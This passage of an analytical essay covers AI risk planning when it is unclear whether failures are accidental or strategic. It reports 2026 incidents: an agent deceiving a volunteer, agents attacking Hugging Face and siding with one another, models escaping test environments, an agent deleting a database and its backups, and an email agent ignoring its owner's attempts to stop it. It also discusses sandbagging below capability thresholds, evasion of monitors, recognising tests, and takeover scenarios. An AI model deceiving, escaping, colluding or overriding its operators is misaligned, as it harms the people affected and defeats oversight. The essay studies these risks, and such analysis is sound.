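Here the agent met a human defence, changed its approach to get past it and hid what it had done from the people it was trying to persuade. It acted as a strategic adversary towards that volunteer, more clearly than most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did towards any person. Its goal was again to complete the exercise. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought the scene was fictional. If it thought the volunteer was a character in the exercise, the episode is weak evidence that it would deceive someone it knew to be real, but still good evidence that it could plan such a deception and adjust it under pressure.

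AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters, so no agent had to break out of its test environment. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond the exercise. AISI doubts that this is the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to succeed by the intended route.

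### Why rare strategy looks like error

The incidents involved newer models than the "hot mess" experiments, and very different tasks. A short calculation shows why this doesn't mean the new evidence supersedes the old, and why ten bad runs in 122 don't confirm that AI misconduct is erratic.

Score a run 1 if the agent does something unsanctioned and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the share of runs that score 1. The right result is always 0, and the average is p. Bias² is therefore p², variance is p(1 − p), and the error is their sum, p. So

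error incoherence = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

If Mythos 5's 43 runs in the British tests are treated as repeats of one task, the share of runs with misconduct, p, is 0.21 and error incoherence is 79 percent. Any misconduct that occurs in fewer than half of runs scores as mostly incoherent, whether the agent presses wrong buttons or invents people to deceive a volunteer, and the score rises further as the misconduct becomes rarer.

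The measure shows how much runs differ from each other, but the British case was dangerous because the steps within one run fitted together well. A planner who wants to know which kind of actor she faces has to read the bad runs, block the route the agent took, and run the task again.

Hägele and colleagues also allowed for incidents like those of 2026. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They worry that where developers have specified the goal badly, the second gap will come to dominate as models improve. OpenAI's account of agents whose training had rewarded elaborate cheating fits that worry well. It does not show that reward hacking explains every case, and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company for treating a deeper problem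 as mostly prosaic. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies log such incidents and that independent researchers investigate, or at least review, how training produced the motives behind the worst of them.

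## Planning for advanced AI when the kind of failure is unknown

In the 2026 incidents, AI systems made mistakes and deliberately got past defences, sometimes within the same week. Nobody knows which kind of failure will matter most in more capable systems, but companies and governments still have to choose safeguards. They can start by working out how likely an adversary must be to justify planning for one.

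### How likely an adversary has to be

Return to the defender with one guard and two targets, A (worth 10) and B (worth 4). Against a hazard that strikes at random, she does best by always guarding A. Against an attacker who watches her, she does best with a mixed strategy that guards A with probability 5/7. Suppose she doesn't know which she faces, and thinks there is a probability q that it is the attacker. Always guarding A then costs her, on average,

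4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q.

The mixed strategy has an expected loss of 20/7, or about 2.9, in both cases. The two policies have the same expected loss when q = 3/7, or about 43 percent. Below that she should always guard A, and above it she should use the mixed strategy. An intermediate policy, such as guarding A 85 percent of the time, never does better than the better of the two.

The threshold is this high because a strike by the attacker does no more damage than the same strike by the hazard. An attacker who gets through might go on to do much more. If each of his successful strikes does k times as much damage, the mixed strategy is better when

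q > 3 / (4k + 3).

| Damage by the attacker, compared with the hazard | Mixed strategy is better when q is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 43% |
| 10 times | 7% |
| 100 times | 0.7% |
| 1,000 times | 0.07% |

So when the worst loss is very large, the defender should position the guard against an adversary, even if the chance of facing one is small. But moving the guard doesn't help much. With k = 100, the attacker still inflicts an average loss of 286 under the mixed strategy. The defender might prefer to close both targets until she has better defences.

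Suppose closing costs 4 in lost business, whatever she is facing. With k = 1 she has no reason to close, because always guarding A never costs more than 4. With k = 100, always guarding A costs 2 + 398q, so she should close once q is above about 0.5 percent. The mixed strategy already costs more than 4 at that point, so she should switch directly from planning for accidents to closing.

Much of the argument about AI policy follows this pattern. People who expect losses of an ordinary size argue about where to put the guards, while people who fear human extinction argue for closing, which here means stopping AI development. But a large enough k can justify closing almost anything, and stopping AI development would delay new medicines while rivals carried on.

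### Why nobody has a good estimate of q

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so they give personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. In the example with k = 100, a forecaster who puts q at 0.1 percent would leave the guard at A, and one who puts it at 10 percent would close.

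Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk from an AI system that pursues unintended goals to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could likewise show whether the AI risk is really above zero, so they want governments to pay for that research.

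They conclude that weighing costs and benefits by such probabilities is unworkable. That goes too far, because a planner who refuses to name a value for q still has to act as if it were above or below the threshold. By doing the calculation, she at least learns which threshold matters, and sometimes every reasonable estimate is on the same side of it.

Evidence about q is also hard to collect. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents has important limits, and that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported. It gives two other cases from 2026 as examples of the danger, one involving the software distributor RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal.

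Many known incidents don't fit either side of q. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April and ended up deleting a company's database and all its backups. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The gym agent looks like an optimiser. It didn't choose its target at random or look for the one where it could do the most harm. A planner facing such an agent should put the guard wherever a shortcut to the agent's task would hurt someone.

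*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a researcher affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard, calls the usual pattern "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at a task or break rules to finish it, but it does not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If that is right, today's models are unlikely to be full adversaries, and developers can use one model to monitor another without fearing that they will conspire. The researcher accepts that this could change as models improve.

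The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits this account, because some agents put helping one another ahead of their own tasks. That makes it less safe to assume that a monitor will never side with the model it is watching.

### Defences that help in either case

Planners who don't know q can look for defences whose value doesn't depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning they expect it to spread and do harm much as earlier technologies did. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but think people can stop it from gaining dangerous power.

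Most of their tools come from engineering and computer security. For example, a company can give each program only the access its job requires, make important actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because reviewers with too much to read start approving everything.

They would also put the main defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster, so training a model to refuse it will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters and secure browsers work no matter who wrote the message, and they would also hinder an AI system acting on its own.

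Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies meant to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect most of these policies, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, to help whatever AI turns out to be. But others, such as encouraging freely available models and competition between developers, would make an extremely capable hostile system harder to control. Restricting AI to a few companies might help to contain such a system, but it concentrates power and lets one flaw affect everyone who relies on the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between these approaches is unlikely to work, much as compromise fails in the guard example.

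The attack on Hugging Face provided some support for their view. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company could not use the most advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models to defend itself, because the Trump administration had made the developers limit their models' cybersecurity abilities. The limits were intended to hinder attackers, but they also hindered Hugging Face, which used Chinese models instead.

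Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to be caught because organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has done well in less important ones. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will switch it off. This is a good way to catch error-prone systems. The most serious objection is that a strategic system could behave well until it had a job worth misusing.

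Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is "a mere engineering problem", although an important one. Developers can examine a model's inner workings, which nobody can do with a human spy, and better AI also helps them detect deception. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that controlling a system is not enough unless developers also give it the right goals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow effects at first do not show that AI resembles earlier inventions. It still says Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because defenders will need powerful AI to keep up with attackers.

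OpenAI believes its monitors would have caught the July attack had they been running, which favours the engineering view. But the agents involved wrote down much of what they were doing, so the case provides little evidence about a system that hides its reasoning well.

Resilience also requires governments to do a great deal of ordinary work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can use a new capability at once, without the slow changes that companies have to make. They also concede that the United States has invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies and organisations to act together. They still prefer resilience to restricting access, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones.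 Restricting access for those months could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used the time to repair their systems, but could otherwise achieve very little.

### When the first failure may be the last

In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's experimental program, spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The accident led to the first computer emergency response team, which began with four part-time workers, but a wider network of such teams wasn't in place until about 2005. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the attack on Hugging Face as a similar accident, one that did little enough harm to learn from before someone attacks on purpose. It warns that there may not be as much time to prepare as there was after the worm.

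Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that this way of learning will fail when it matters most. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers train AI systems without knowing exactly what goals the training produces. A system far more capable than people and with different goals would, they argue, benefit from taking control of resources and preventing anyone from switching it off. It would also have a reason to wait until it was likely to win, so people would have no chance to learn from its first serious attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international agreement to stop anyone from building such a system.

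Engineers face part of this problem with a space probe. They can test every component on the ground, but they can't repair the probe after launch. Unlike AI developers, they don't have to worry that it behaved well during testing in order to be launched.

The book illustrates the danger with a story about an AI called Sable. As *It's 2030 and we fucked up* summarises it, Sable manipulates its own training, copies itself out of the company's computers and releases a virus, so that people desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to equipment. The researcher objects that this depends on a sudden jump in ability. The researcher thinks *AI 2027*, a scenario in which each system helps to build a slightly less trustworthy successor, is more realistic, and expects to see warning signs if that happens.

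Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their argument doesn't depend on Sable. A chess beginner can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing what moves the champion will make. Narayanan and Kapoor think games are a poor guide. Computers beat people at chess because fast calculation decides the result, but chance limits how well anyone can predict an election. People can also use AI tools themselves.

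That is a good reason to doubt the near-certainty in the book's title, but a weaker reason to feel safe. A hostile system might only need to be much better than people at breaking into computers and have a few months before anyone noticed. Gradual progress also helps only if people respond to the warning signs.

### Careless defenders

Stories about AI takeover usually give the machine extraordinary abilities, on the assumption that the people opposing it are reasonably competent. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) questions that assumption. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, but the essay argues that a system slightly better than people might be enough to take over.

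It gives examples of carelessness from the AI industry. At OpenAI, a programming error once reversed the scores used to train a model. People had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the training pushed the model to produce as much of it as possible. The staff were asleep and found out only when the training had finished. The director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an agent to her email. It began deleting messages and kept going despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer.

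Take again three independent barriers that each fail once in 100 times, so that all three fail together once in a million. Switching barriers off can make this far more frequent, even if the attacker becomes no more capable. If staff leave each barrier off a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all three fail about one time in 770. If one manager switches off all three together for a tenth of the time, they all fail one time in ten.

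In the essay's hypothetical examples, an official orders a company to turn off its safety measures because they slow it down, and a company rejects a safeguard because it adds 2 percent to its costs. The essay also predicts that some people will openly help a dangerous system, for profit or because they prefer its goals. These failures would weaken a plan based on resilience as well as one based on restriction, because both depend on people doing their jobs.

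The best objection, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that a moderately capable AI in a careless world might do enough damage to stop AI research long before it could kill everyone. For example, programs that are good at hacking but bad at writing secure code might fill the internet with scams and malware until large-scale AI development became impractical. Another reader hopes that a damaging near miss would make organisations more careful. The essay's author shares that hope and thinks most futures in which people survive include something like this.

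By this reply, survival depends on the first disaster being small enough to learn from, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it will be. The examples are blunders that people noticed and mostly repaired, so they can't show how often carelessness leads to disaster. But the July attack fits the essay's argument well, since OpenAI had missed early signs and left its monitors off.

### Combining safety and security

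Qi, Narayanan and colleagues want developers and regulators to assess every system against both accidents and attacks. They advise model testers to state which kind of opponent they have in mind. For instance, a hidden watermark can help honest users recognise AI-generated text, but a determined forger can remove it. A law requiring watermarks may therefore work well for labelling but badly for catching fraud.

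Protecting against attacks can also worsen ordinary performance. Suppose an image-recognition program correctly identifies 95 percent of ordinary pictures but only 5 percent of pictures that an attacker has doctored. A version trained to resist attack correctly identifies 87 percent of ordinary pictures and 45 percent of doctored ones. The trained version is right more often overall only if more than one picture in six is doctored.

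Telling planners to combine the two approaches arguably does not help them when the approaches conflict. Qi and colleagues offer a partial answer. Where a failure would be catastrophic, they want security strong enough to limit the harm even in the worst case. This agrees with the guard example, in which a larger worst loss justifies planning for an adversary at a lower value of q.

Their framework also treats loss of control over an AI system as a safety problem rather than a security one, so a company could follow it closely and never test whether its own model works around its safeguards. Gutfraind and Bier address this gap by advising engineers to treat language models as potential adversaries, and they list out-of-control AI alongside business rivals and malicious insiders. Some developers already plan for the possibility that the model itself is hostile.

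### Capability thresholds and safety cases

The largest AI companies have written policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. A company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests each new model against it. The company promises stronger protection against theft and misuse if a model reaches the threshold.

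A threshold, like the design basis threat for a nuclear plant, specifies what the company should prepare for without estimating how often an attack will happen. But the design basis threat describes an attacker, while most thresholds describe a weapon that an attacker might use. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* points out that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI often cover cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In these cases the strategic adversary is a person who uses the model as a tool.

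Thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research are different because the danger may come from the model itself. They still rely on tests in which the model is supposed to do its best. An error-prone model will show roughly what it can do, although clumsy testing may miss some of it. A strategic model could fail on purpose to stay below the threshold.

The companies also set the thresholds themselves and pay for the safeguards that the thresholds trigger. This gives them a more direct conflict of interest than the nuclear industry had when it commented on the design basis threat.

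A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish several arguments an AI developer could make, and the main ones rely on different assumptions about the model.

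| The developer argues that the model | Does the argument hold against a strategic model? |
|---|---|
| could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Yes, if it did its best when tested |
| could not get past the safeguards | Only if the testers attacked them at least as skilfully as the model could |
| would not try to cause a catastrophe | Only if the developer has good evidence about its goals |

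The argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm is the easiest to check, but it stops being true as models improve. Developers then have to rely on their safeguards or on the model's goals. A safety case, like a nuclear plant's safety analysis, can also give false confidence if it omits a route to failure that nobody has thought of.

### Pauses and outside evaluators

A company can also pause training for a while. OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

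A pause stops both mistakes and deliberate attacks if the company stops using the model internally as well as training it. Its lasting value depends on what the company changes before it starts again. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Before resuming, it blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

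Like the mock attacks at nuclear plants, these exercises tested defences against a strategic adversary. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its programmers had fixed the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. Repairing it will help many organisations outside AI research.

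According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open how many routes would take more effort to exploit. OpenAI's test also depended on the attacking agents reporting everything they found, but an error-prone agent might miss a weakness, and a strategic one might conceal it for later use. The 11-day pause was long enough to repair known weaknesses but probably too short to find out why a model looks for them.

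Outside evaluators can check the company as well as the model. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but, as The Straits Times notes, METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

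Some critics want the law to go further. MINT Lab's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to be able to shut their systems down. An off switch works well for a malfunctioning system, but it works against a strategic one only if the system can't first disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere, so the developer would have to test the switch under attack. The journalist Garrison Lovely would ban training runs larger than those that produced the escaped models and seek an agreement with China that each side could verify. His plan is based on the view that AI systems are unpredictable and become more dangerous as they become more capable, which could be true of both strategic and error-prone systems.

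LawAI, a research institute, recommends policies that keep options open, because nobody knows what the most capable systems will be able to do or what risks they will bring. Under this approach, a government unsure of q might build the ability to inspect AI companies and stop training runs, even before deciding whether it will ever need these powers. But a later government could misuse them.

### Offering AI systems something to lose

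Deterrence also works by making peace more attractive. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply this idea to AI systems with their own goals. They argue that if people can switch off such a system or change its goals at will, each side has a reason to strike first. They propose letting these systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Each side could then profit from continued trade, and would lose that profit by attacking.

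Suppose a system would gain 100 from a successful attack, lose 50 from a failed one, and gain 40 from peaceful trade. If its chance of success is p, an attack is worth 150p − 50 to it, so it should keep the peace as long as p is below 60 percent. If it becomes capable enough to succeed 90 percent of the time, an attack is worth 85, and trade has to be worth more than that for the system to keep the peace. A more capable system may earn more from trade, but it may also need people less.

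The offer also has to be believable. Developers often test models in invented situations, so a model would have reason to suspect that a promised payment was another test. It might also expect its owner to retrain it before paying. Salib and Goldstein propose giving the model rights that courts would enforce, but a court can do little for a model its owner has already deleted.

Incentives of this kind do not prevent mistakes. They may not work on optimisers either, if an agent is only trying to finish its current task. For those agents, developers could try something simpler, such as giving credit for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. That might have removed part of the motive for the July attack, which centred on unsolved tasks. Rewards during training differ from a bargain, however, because they change the model's later behaviour instead of offering it something in exchange.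 They can also teach the model to call hard tasks impossible.

### What changes as systems become more capable

The security specialist Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing before the July attack was "totally normal" and that people had done such tests for years. But the models had become capable enough for a mistake in a test to affect real systems. As models become more capable, developers can expect fewer failures to stay inside the laboratory, where they can study and correct them easily.

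Growing use of AI also makes it more likely that one flaw will appear in many places at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working against it. If the copies were as independent as employees, one would be hostile on average, and the others might report it. But because the copies share the same training, they may be more likely to be either all hostile or all not. The average is still one, but if all are hostile, no copy will report the problem, and a monitor built from the same model may fail too.

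Copies of a model do not always act alike, because they receive different instructions and inputs. For example, some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. A company can reduce the risk of shared failures by using monitors from another developer, but models trained on similar text may still share some weaknesses.

Testing becomes less informative if models get better at recognising tests. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is strategic, meaning that it behaves well when it recognises a test and badly otherwise. A harmless model would always behave well. If a strategic model recognises 90 percent of tests, it has only a 12 percent chance of passing 20 in a row, so 20 clean results should reduce the tester's estimate from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, the same 20 results should reduce her estimate only to 8.3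 percent, and she would need about 210 clean results to reach 1.3 percent. If it recognises every test, clean results should not change her estimate.
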